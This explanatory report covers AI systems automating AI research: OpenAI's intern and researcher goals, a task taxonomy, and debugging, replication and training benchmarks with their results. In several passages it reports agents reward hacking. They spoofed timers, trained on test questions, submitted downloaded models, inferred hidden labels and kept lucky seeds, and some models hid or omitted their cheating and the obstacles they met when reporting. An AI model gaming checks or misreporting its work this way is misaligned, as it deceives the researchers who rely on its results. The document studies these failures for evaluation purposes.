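# What separates an AI research intern from an autonomous AI researcher

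## The two levels and the tasks that make up AI research

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones, and they distinguish those systems by how much of the research they can take over. A research intern is a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a trained person days. An autonomous researcher is a system that can take a broad research aim, choose the questions and methods, and deliver a sound result with little human help. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, popularized the two titles in October 2025 by setting a target date for each. It calls the higher level an "automated AI researcher".

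The distinction matters because a system that does AI research well could speed up the development of its successor. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held on this prospect in July 2025. The participants worried that people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to what it produced. They disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. Some companies' safety frameworks now define levels of AI research ability at which the company must add safeguards.

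### What AI researchers do all day

A language model is a program that learns to produce useful text and code, first from enormous amounts of text and then from rounds of practice and feedback. Most AI research consists of changing something about that process, such as the text, the model's design or the way it practices, and testing whether the model improves. Each attempt needs a training run, which takes minutes to months on specialized chips (GPUs).

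Two overlapping jobs are central to this work at most leading companies. As Toner and colleagues describe them, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, find bugs and assemble datasets.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their working days. They described a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, builds an experiment, runs it, studies the result and starts again. The loop often contains smaller ones. For example, a bug halfway through an experiment calls for its own hypothesis about the cause and its own test. One interviewee had spent at least a month building variants of a single component of a language model, and tracked training jobs by hand in a spreadsheet.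 Another guessed that debugging took about 70% of coding time, if debugging means everything that happens after the code first fails.

Six of the eight said that planning and choosing a hypothesis were extremely important, but by their accounts these tasks took little dedicated time. Most of the hours went to engineering and debugging. The share of working time that a machine takes over is therefore a poor measure of how much of the research it does, because it could take over most of the hours without making the early choices that determine whether the work is worth doing.

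The time spent on each research task has changed since 2024. By April 2026, OpenAI was using its coding tool, Codex, for most of its programming, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), an interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning.

### Agents, scaffolds and checkable tasks

Codex is an agent, which is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and the web. A plain chatbot returns an answer and waits, whereas an agent fixing a bug opens the files, edits a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for hours.

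To do this, the model needs a scaffold (Pachocki and many engineers say "harness"), the software around it that supplies tools, memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents. A better scaffold can raise the performance of the same model, so any test of an agent tests both the model and the scaffold. Pachocki expects general-purpose scaffolds to serve many fields, and does not expect building them to hold the models back.

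Research tasks also differ in whether their results can be checked automatically. A checkable task is one whose result a program can score or verify without human judgment, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof holds. OpenAI has used mathematics as a guide for this reason. Pachocki pointed out that it is much easier to tell whether someone has solved a math problem than whether someone has written a good piece of software, and math problems can be as hard as one likes. Checkable tasks also suit reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the scores. An open-ended question has no fixed metric, and the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer.

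The boundary is less firm than it looks. Pachocki gives the example of a math or coding problem that takes a year to solve but has a perfectly clear test of success. That test doesn't help anyone decide what to do on the first day. He concludes that long tasks and vague tasks are hard for largely the same reason, and that models will need to learn to judge partial progress.

### The two job titles

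OpenAI announced its goals in a livestream on October 28, 2025. In a post the next day, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), chief executive Sam Altman restated them as a research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote. The post did not define either title.

Altman explained why he wanted a researcher as the target when someone asked him when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded". He would rather define an automated researcher than look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that, under Pachocki's roadmap, the intern would speed up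 human research and the researcher would run independent projects.

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that by a research intern he meant a system to which one could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported. Then, on September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that the company had met this first goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, including jobs on which a skilled researcher would spend "a few days".

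Each qualifier narrows the claim:

- **Well-defined tasks.** Somebody else has already decided what to find out, and usually how.
- **Human direction.** People may correct or unblock the system along the way. At OpenAI they often need to: agents there finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November.
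- **A few days.** This is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the machine runs. OpenAI also commits itself only to "including" such tasks, and its definition sets no success rate. A system that completed one multi-day task in three might qualify as readily as a system that completed nine in ten.

Even at the higher level, OpenAI describes a system overseen by people. In the September statement, the company says it aims for an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision", and adds that its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Pachocki, who imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", also wants "people in charge and setting the goals".

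In June 2026 he and Altman went further, writing in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing". The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes their new forecast for March 2028, that AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". This is much more modest than forecasting a system that runs independent projects. The September statement went back to the original title and kept the date.

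Both levels have human supervision. Pachocki told Unsupervised Learning that they differ in how long the system works mostly on its own, "or the specificity of the task" that people must give it. He expected that in 2026 systems could carry out a particular technical idea, such as a different way to run an evaluation, but not an instruction as broad as improving a model's abilities or solving alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend).

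His two measures can diverge. An agent might spend a week on a job specified in full detail, or answer a vague request badly in an hour. A long run by itself is therefore weak evidence that a system has reached the higher level.

### Sixty tasks in six phases

OpenAI's definition gives the size of the intern's tasks but not their kind. To classify them by kind, the company has adopted a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published in June 2026. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which work machines might take over, but its task descriptions are too broad for AI research. One entry for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which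 covers nearly everything they do.

Denain, Kwon and Ho divided the work of a leading AI company into six phases, which OpenAI glosses roughly as follows:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, the hardware beneath them, and the service that users reach.
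- **Analyze:** experiments, models, how models fare in use, and work from outside.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each phase splits into smaller groups, and the groups into over sixty tasks. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs and catching problems as they emerge, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the public service stable. The authors split a task when they thought AI would take over two parts of it at very different times. They divided tasks especially finely around research taste, which is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe is one example.

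They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do all of it; AI contributes nothing. |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for looking something up or polishing a text, but the work goes on as before. |
| 2 | Assists | AI noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything. |
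| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves. |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. |

The ratings are the authors' judgments. They call them "quite subjective" and suggest that others find better methods, such as benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring procedure) inside the companies. They also concede that a list of human tasks may mislead, because future systems might make progress in ways very unlike human research, and some tasks might become unnecessary. For example, agents with other ways to share results may never need to write a summary memo.

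Even so, the scale is useful because it applies to one task at a time. OpenAI's intern, working under human direction, sounds like level 3 or 4, but only on well-defined tasks. The same system could be at level 4 for most of "Build" and level 1 for most of "Decide". When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it.

### One problem, two requests

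Suppose a company has a small language model that is bad at arithmetic. Before training, engineers pass the text through a data filter, which removes low-quality documents, and they can set the filter to be lenient or strict.

The intern receives a request to train the model three times, with the filter at three strengths, and report its arithmetic score each time. The agent prepares three datasets, starts three runs, restarts any that crash, tests each model and reports the scores. This may take days and a good deal of skill, but the person who wrote the request had already decided that the filter was worth suspecting and chosen the experiment and the measure.

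The researcher receives another: find out what is holding back the model's arithmetic, and what to do about it. One of the people whom Owen interviewed gave a near twin of this request as an example of what would be harder to automate: a model scores 75% on some test, it needs to reach 80%, and the agent has to figure out how. The second request adds these decisions:

- What exactly is wrong? The model may fail at long sums, or it may calculate correctly and write the answer in a form that the test does not accept.
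- Which causes deserve attention? The training text may contain too few worked sums, the filter may be discarding pages full of numbers, or the model may simply be too small.
- Which cause should come first, and how much computing time is it worth?
- What experiment could tell the causes apart? A stricter filter also leaves less text, so a lower score could come from either change unless the researcher holds the amount of text constant.
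- How many repeat runs does it take to distinguish a real difference from luck?
- Is a surprising score a discovery or a bug?
- Will a remedy that works on the small model work on a large one?
- When should the researcher drop a line of inquiry, and when is the evidence good enough to stop?
- What should the company do if the remedy for arithmetic makes the model worse at something else?

In Epoch AI's terms, the first request is almost entirely "Build" and "Run", with a short report at the end. The second starts in "Decide" and returns there after every result. A colleague can confirm the three scores by repeating the runs, but a diagnosis has no known correct answer to compare it with, so whoever receives it has to judge the reasoning behind it.

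## Writing, running and debugging experiments

The engineer who asks for three training runs, each with the filter at a different strength, wants scores that can be compared fairly. Someone has to write the code, start the runs and keep them going. Someone also has to check the results, because a run can finish on time with a plausible score and still be worthless.

### How a debugging episode goes

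Some bugs crash the program. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several from tests in which agents reran the code of published papers. In one test, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran a program that sorts data into classes, and the program crashed. It loaded its data through 16 helper processes, which communicate through special files whose addresses the operating system limits to 108 bytes. The agent was working in a deeply nested folder, which made the address too long. The crash gave the agent a place to start looking for the fault, which had nothing to do with the science. The agent found the cause, set the number of helpers to zero and reran the program to the end.

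Many bugs in machine learning produce no error message. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time until its predictions fit the data, and this procedure runs on almost any data of the right shape. If a tenth of the examples are mislabeled, training still runs and the model still improves, but less than it should. The researcher usually has no correct score to compare the result with, because the experiment was meant to find that score.

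Suppose the three runs finish, and the model trained with the strict filter scores 12 points lower in arithmetic than the other two. This symptom could be a real finding, because the strict filter may be discarding pages full of numbers. It could also be a bug, and there are several candidates:

- The agent may have saved only part of the strictly filtered text.
- The scoring program may reject a correct answer written as "1,204" because it expects "1204".
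- The run may have crashed overnight and, on restarting, gone back to the first page of the text instead of the page where it stopped.

Each explanation predicts something different, and checking them takes far fewer resources than retraining the model. Reading thirty of the rejected answers would show whether the scoring is at fault, and counting the documents would show whether the dataset is incomplete. A record of the text used in training would show whether the model was trained on the first half twice and never on the second.

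If the record shows this, the agent can fix the bug with a few lines of code that save the position in the text along with the model, and then repeat the run. If the gap shrinks from 12 points to 5, either another bug remains or the filter really does some harm. The agent should also inspect the other two runs, which may have restarted in the same way with less effect on their results.

A bug can also raise a score. For example, if some test questions end up in the training text, the model can recall the answers. People are less inclined to look for a bug when the result is good.

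### OpenAI's test on its own bugs

OpenAI published the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, a test built from such episodes, alongside its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. It was part of a new set of tests for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research. OpenAI had found that models were nearing the top score on one older test, and that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test's conditions.

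The evaluation tests whether a model can solve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that originally took experienced researchers at the company hours to days. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider gains in research ability, because many of the tasks consist of searching through large amounts of information rather than building new infrastructure.

The evaluation also includes six alignment-auditing tasks based on real experiments in which OpenAI had found a misbehaving model or a flawed environment (the simulated setting in which a model practices). The agent has to rediscover the problem without being told what to look for.

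OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, reports a score of 78.05%. This equals 32 of 41, which suggests the six auditing tasks are either among the 41 or scored separately. OpenAI called the score a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but placed it below its indicative threshold for High capability, a level in its safety framework that calls for further safeguards. It concluded that research debugging was "not fully solved".

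With 41 bugs in the set, each one changes the score by 2.4 points. People eventually fixed every bug, so the human score without a time limit is 100% by construction. An agent that fixes 32 of them in minutes may still save a great deal of work, but the score doesn't measure speed.

By November, OpenAI had determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is the first model OpenAI has released that does. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. The rating covers self-improvement as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the 41 bugs Astra fixes.

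### Writing kernels

Another test in the same set, KernelGen 1P, is about code speed. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a specialized chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A training run repeats the same operations a huge number of times, so a faster kernel can make the whole run cheaper.

The agent writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. It receives a workspace, reference materials and tests of correctness and speed, and must write a correct kernel that runs faster than a baseline. It can't rely on familiarity alone, because public code for this hardware is probably much rarer than public code for ordinary GPUs.

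OpenAI lists three shortcuts that it treats as invalid:

- **Host-side compute.** The agent does the calculation on the computer's ordinary processor instead of the chip.
- **Benchmark spoofing.** The agent fakes the measurement, for example by interfering with the timer.
- **Overfitting to the grading harness.** The agent writes a kernel that suits the particular tests and would fail or slow down on other inputs.

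All three are forms of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Using such a kernel in a training run would either gain the researcher nothing or corrupt the run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra "performs strongly" on the test. However, GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shortcuts are harder to catch when the agent doesn't mention them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, the model often played down its cheating or left it out of its final message to the user, although it had described the same strategies as cheating in its private reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models, the newest, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to the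 OpenAI summary that Mowshowitz reproduces. Those obstacles may be the most useful part of the report for an engineer deciding whether to trust a run.

### Rerunning a published paper

Replication means rebuilding a published result from its paper or code. It is a convenient test of an agent because the paper already contains the result the agent should reach.

CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests the easier version of reproducing a paper's results, in which the agent has the original code. The tasks come from computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, the data and a short file of notes. It has to install the right software, work out which scripts to run, run them and answer questions about the output, such as which group in a medical study had the highest median value. A task counts as solved only if every answer is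 right. The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4o, solved 21% of the hardest tasks.

Agents have since solved almost all of the test. Nadgir and colleagues read the records of strong agents' attempts and found errors in 15 of the 45 hardest tasks, such as wrong reference answers or problems that nobody could solve. They also found 20 tasks where an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file left in the folder. These faults were hard to see earlier because weaker agents seldom got far enough to run into them.

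The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. These are some of the scores that Nadgir and colleagues report for three models, each in three scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | The model maker's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

Some of the columns use different settings for how long the model reasons, so small gaps mean little. The 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 is more meaningful because the model and reasoning setting were the same in both cases. On the task with the overlong address, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own scaffold found the fault and fixed it. In CORE-Agent, the same model instead encountered an empty data folder caused by broken links. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

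That episode fits a wider pattern. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and made a targeted fix, compared with 67.8% when they abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own version. Agents may rewrite the code mainly on harder tasks, which would exaggerate the difference, but Nadgir and colleagues found almost the same gap on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

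Another 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, tested whether the skill carries over to other fields. The best agents solved all of them. All these models now have successors, and rerunning an author's working code no longer distinguishes the leading agents from one another.

### Rebuilding a result from the paper alone

Replicating a paper is much harder without its code. Papers leave out details their authors thought too small to mention, and a wrong guess about one of them can make the results worse without causing an error.

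Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, built PaperBench to test this. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and has to write all the code and run the experiments, without using the original code. Each paper's authors helped write its marking scheme, which breaks the replication into ever smaller requirements, 8,316 across all 20 papers. Some concern whether the code for a step is correct, others whether it runs, and others whether the results match the paper. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average.

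The best agent in the first tests, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an average of 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

The 21% scores on PaperBench and CORE-Bench measure different things. On CORE-Bench, the agent fully solved about one task in five. On PaperBench, an agent could score 21% by writing plausible code for many parts of a paper without reproducing any of its main results. Partial credit gives a finer measure of progress, but completing a fifth of a replication is of little use to a researcher who needs to know whether a paper's claim holds up.

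### Agents and people on the same papers

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment to measure how much an agent helps a person replicate a result, which benchmarks don't measure. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They worked in 50 sessions of up to three hours each, and in half of them they had an agent that used GPT-5.4.

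Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions ran out of time and none of the sessions with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything itself once the person had started it. The other six needed interventions, in which a person corrects, redirects or unblocks the agent. One agent made a major error and had to be redirected. Another spent a long time on a wrong approach before it stopped to check with the person, as its instructions required.

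The evaluators most often credited the agents with setting up the software and running the code. This is the slow part of the job, so the time saving is plausible. But all five evaluators were among the paper's authors, and they had no verified answers to check their work against except the results printed in the papers. The experiment therefore shows that agents made the work faster, but not whether they made it more accurate.

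### Is debugging purely intern work?

In all these tests, someone has done part of the job before the agent starts. Someone had confirmed that the code behind each CORE-Bench task runs, so an agent that gets a strange result can safely assume the mistake is its own, whereas in ordinary research the paper may be wrong. Someone had also decided that the experiment was worth running, and the conference that accepted the PaperBench papers had filtered out most ideas that led nowhere. OpenAI's 41 bugs are all ones that people noticed, so the set can't include a bug that still distorts an experiment at the company without anyone suspecting it.

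Repairing a known fault fits the definition of an intern well, because a person points to the symptom and the agent can usually check its own fix by rerunning the program. Noticing a fault like the one in the arithmetic example takes a sense of how such experiments usually turn out, which is close to what people mean by research taste. The low score with the strict filter agrees with a sensible guess about what strict filters do, and many people would have reported it as a finding. To suspect a fault, a researcher has to feel that a 12-point drop is too large for a filter that removes, say, 3% of the text.

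Some evidence suggests that agents are weak at this. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failed attempts on CORE-Bench v1.1 by cause. The largest group, with 18 failures, was wrong calculations or the wrong choice of measure. In one case, an agent computed all four values in question but reported the wrong one.

They also asked five agents, after each run, how confident they were in the result. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32.1%. Underconfidence alone would be easy to correct for, but the ratings were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, even though that number didn't correlate with the outcome. An agent that judges a run by how many errors it met will trust a result that is wrong because of a bug that raised no error.

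Agents can catch their own mistakes without being told about them. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 used an image model to read the answer off a chart, and the image model picked the wrong group. The agent had also written its own version of the analysis, saw that the two results disagreed, and computed the values directly to check. OpenAI's auditing tasks test this habit more deliberately, but six tasks are too few to show how common it is.

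An engineer can turn part of this judgment into instructions. The request for three training runs could require the agent to confirm that each model was trained on every document once, and to read a sample of the rejected answers before reporting a score. An intern can follow such a list reliably, but the list covers only bugs that someone has already thought of.

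## Solving problems whose answers can be checked automatically

Once an experiment runs reliably, an agent can repeat it with one change after another and keep the changes that raise the score. This is the kind of research agents do best. They have beaten human researchers at some of it, and in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, they have settled questions that had been open for years.

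### How the loop works

The agent proposes a change, runs the changed program, reads the score, and keeps or discards the change. Then it starts again, usually from the best version so far.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) includes a condensed record of one such run. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one GPU to improve a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

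1. The agent tested the untrained model on 20 problems. The model solved none.
2. It searched the web for programming exercises, wrote a training program, and added a filter to keep HumanEval's own problems out of the training data.
3. It started training on about 203,000 examples. The run timed out after 5 hours and 42 minutes, 38% of the way through.
4. With less than four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The new model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
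5. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%.

The calls to Claude cost $4.62. Nothing in this record is especially clever. The agent lost more than half its time by misjudging how long the first run would take, but it recovered because each attempt ended in a clear result.

Agents do well on these problems mainly because the answers can be checked automatically. An agent doesn't have to know in advance which ideas are good, as long as it can produce plausible ones and test them easily. CORE-Bench showed that agents judge their own results poorly, but this does less harm when they get a score after every attempt.

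Such tasks are also useful for training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces many of them, so that developers can train a model on agents' attempts.

### Contests and training speed

RE-Bench, which the research group METR released in 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents with human experts under equal time limits. It consists of seven AI research tasks with an eight-hour limit, according to the benchmark comparison in *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026). In the first results, agents did better when both had two hours, and people did better when both had longer. Those agents are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how current agents compare with people.

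MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in the same year, draws 75 tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Kampa and colleagues write that an agent has 24 hours and that the benchmark compares the agent's result with the original contest's medal thresholds.

OpenAI now uses a revised version with 72 problems. It kept the most informative contests and replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026, such as the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge. An agent may submit up to three times, see how it did on the test data, and improve its solution. OpenAI now ranks the agent's solution among a set of strong solutions it generated beforehand using extra computing power. An agent at the 60th percentile has beaten 60% of those reference solutions, rather than 60% of the people who entered the contest.

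Another test in OpenAI's set, NanoGPT, concerns the speed of training. The agent receives one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, and the code for training a small language model. It can change the code and settings, but the trained model must still predict text to a target standard. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves:

**score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time**

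If training takes 60 minutes with the original code and 20 with the agent's version, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 60, or 0.67. The best human solution scores 0.7238, which in this example would mean training in about 16 and a half minutes. A version slower than the original scores 0, and a score of 1 would require training to take no time. Each doubling of speed therefore adds less to the score than the one before. Going from 20 minutes to 10, for example, adds only 0.17.

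OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT, but cautions that the test doesn't show that a model can design and operate training runs at the scale of OpenAI's leading models. Before starting a run at that scale, a researcher also has to reduce the risk of an expensive failure.

### Training a model to do better on a test

PostTrainBench, the source of the ten-hour run above, covers more of the research process. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The agent gets a base model, one GPU, internet access and a benchmark to improve on, but no starter code or training data. Rank and colleagues pair each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 tasks. A language model checks for cheating, and a run that cheats gets the original base model's score.

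The final score is an average weighted toward benchmarks where normal post-training brings smaller gains. A point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

Scores have risen quickly. The base models average 7.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, raised this to 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the first published results in March 2026 with 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% by November, and describes a specialized system that scored 39.0%. The versions post-trained by the base models' makers average 51.1%. The November comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

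The early gains were less impressive than they look. Base models fail many questions because they don't answer in the required format. On GPQA they score 8.5%, although guessing would yield 25%. Rank and colleagues found that showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. In March, the best agent's result was only about five points above that. The lead has since grown to about 20 points, so recent agents must be teaching the models more than the format.

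The averages also combine very different results:

| Benchmark | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 20.4% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
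| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 1.7% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |

Agents beat the makers on function calls, which have an exact form that a model can probably learn in a few hours of training. They are still far behind on competition math and creative writing.

Even the agent's win on function calls is not quite a win over the makers' engineers, because the two have different goals. The makers use thousands of GPU hours to build one model that can chat, write code, reason and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent has ten hours to raise a single score. If the company with the weak arithmetic model gave an agent this kind of task, the agent could train the model only on arithmetic, and the score would not show any other abilities the model had lost.

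OpenAI uses a smaller version, PostTrainBench Lite, with 12 tasks and five hours for each. Its score is the share of the gap between the base model and a reference model that the agent closes:

**score = (agent's model − base model) ÷ (reference model − base model)**

Suppose the base model scores 20 on a benchmark and the reference model, which has had ordinary post-training, scores 60. An agent that raises the base model to 50 gets a score of (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.75. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that reached 70 would get no more credit than one that reached 60. On function calling, the capped score therefore doesn't show any lead an agent has over the reference model's developers.

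### What the search strategy adds

Agents on PostTrainBench tend to stay with the first method they choose and adjust its details. *TrainExplorer* reports a strategy switch rate of 9.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general scaffold, and 37.5% for the TrainExplorer scaffold. In TrainExplorer, the agent uses a library of over 300 research papers to come up with alternatives, and it can change only one component at a time, so it can tell which change made the difference. With GLM-5.2 as the model in both scaffolds, the score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%.

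Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, instead wrote down the habits of experienced engineers as fixed procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9% with these procedures, so part of what an agent achieves in the loop can come from human expertise in its scaffold. The size of the gain is uncertain because, without the procedures, GPT-5.4 scored from 19.0% to 23.2% in tests by three groups.

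*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of strategy by comparing six research agents that differed in how they chose what to try next. The agents worked on 18 machine learning tasks, such as making a model fairer or protecting the privacy of its training data. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and a budget of 100 experiments per task.

The simplest agent was Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It uses greedy search, which means it keeps a change only if the score improves. The most elaborate, The AI Scientist v2, uses tree search, which means it keeps several versions and extends the most promising ones. It also keeps a journal of what it has learned. On average, greedy search improved the result by 0.192 and tree search by 0.193, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst possible score to the best. The two weakest agents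 improved it by 0.132.

Despite the near tie, greedy search's rank depended on the task. It came first where small changes often helped, but sixth of seven where most changes failed. It discards any version that isn't immediately better, so it can't keep a temporarily worse version that would lead to a better design. Zou and colleagues built the seventh agent to start greedily and branch out when progress stalls, and it reached 0.208.

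This last gain is small, and Zou and colleagues had the idea after studying results on the same 18 tasks. The wider comparison is stronger evidence that strategy matters, because the same model's average improvement ranged from 0.132 to 0.208 across strategies. Spending more on model calls had no measurable relation to the result.

### Nine agents on an open research problem

The tasks so far mostly reward an agent for improving on known methods. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an attempt to solve an open problem in alignment research, which is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this problem by training a strong model, the student, on labels from a weak model, the teacher, which makes mistakes. The aim is for the student to perform as well as it would have if every label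 had been correct.

The main experiment used pairs of chatbot answers, and the models had to judge which answer was better. The measure is called performance gap recovered:

**gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (correctly trained student − teacher)**

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a correctly trained student is right 80% of the time. A method that recovers 0.23 of the gap produces a student that is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 0.97 raises that to 79.4%.

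Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 at best. Then nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own computing environment and a forum for sharing findings. They recovered 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favors the agents in some respects. They worked for many more hours than two people can in a week, and the people were tuning existing methods, not inventing new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede let them optimize against the test data. People also helped the agents succeed by giving each one a different, loosely described direction. Without those directions, the agents clustered around a few approaches and made slower progress.

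Even so, some of the ideas were original. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, and one method struck them as "alien". This method checks whether examples that the strong model represents similarly internally have the same label from the teacher, then trains the student on the half of the examples whose labels best fit this pattern. It recovered 0.75 of the gap.

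Results in other settings were mixed. The best method also worked on math and programming data after the researchers tuned it. Another worked on math but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker there. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could be chance. They suspect that they used the larger model's knowledge poorly, so the method may not be at fault. Still, recovering most of the gap between two small models has not yet led to an improvement in a commercial one.

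### Raising the score without solving the problem

The same agents also engaged in reward hacking. Some used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers. Some repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden labels by watching how the score changed between submissions. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

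Rank and colleagues saw cruder forms of reward hacking on PostTrainBench. Some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work. The loop makes this more likely because it keeps whatever raises the score.

An honest agent can also end up with a misleading score. Suppose it tries 100 versions of a model, all of which would get 70% right in the long run, and tests each on the same 200 questions. Luck will put some above 70% and others below. If each version's luck is independent, the best will typically score about 78%. The agent will keep that version, which would score around 70% on new questions. The agent has overfit to the test by selecting partly for success on those particular questions.

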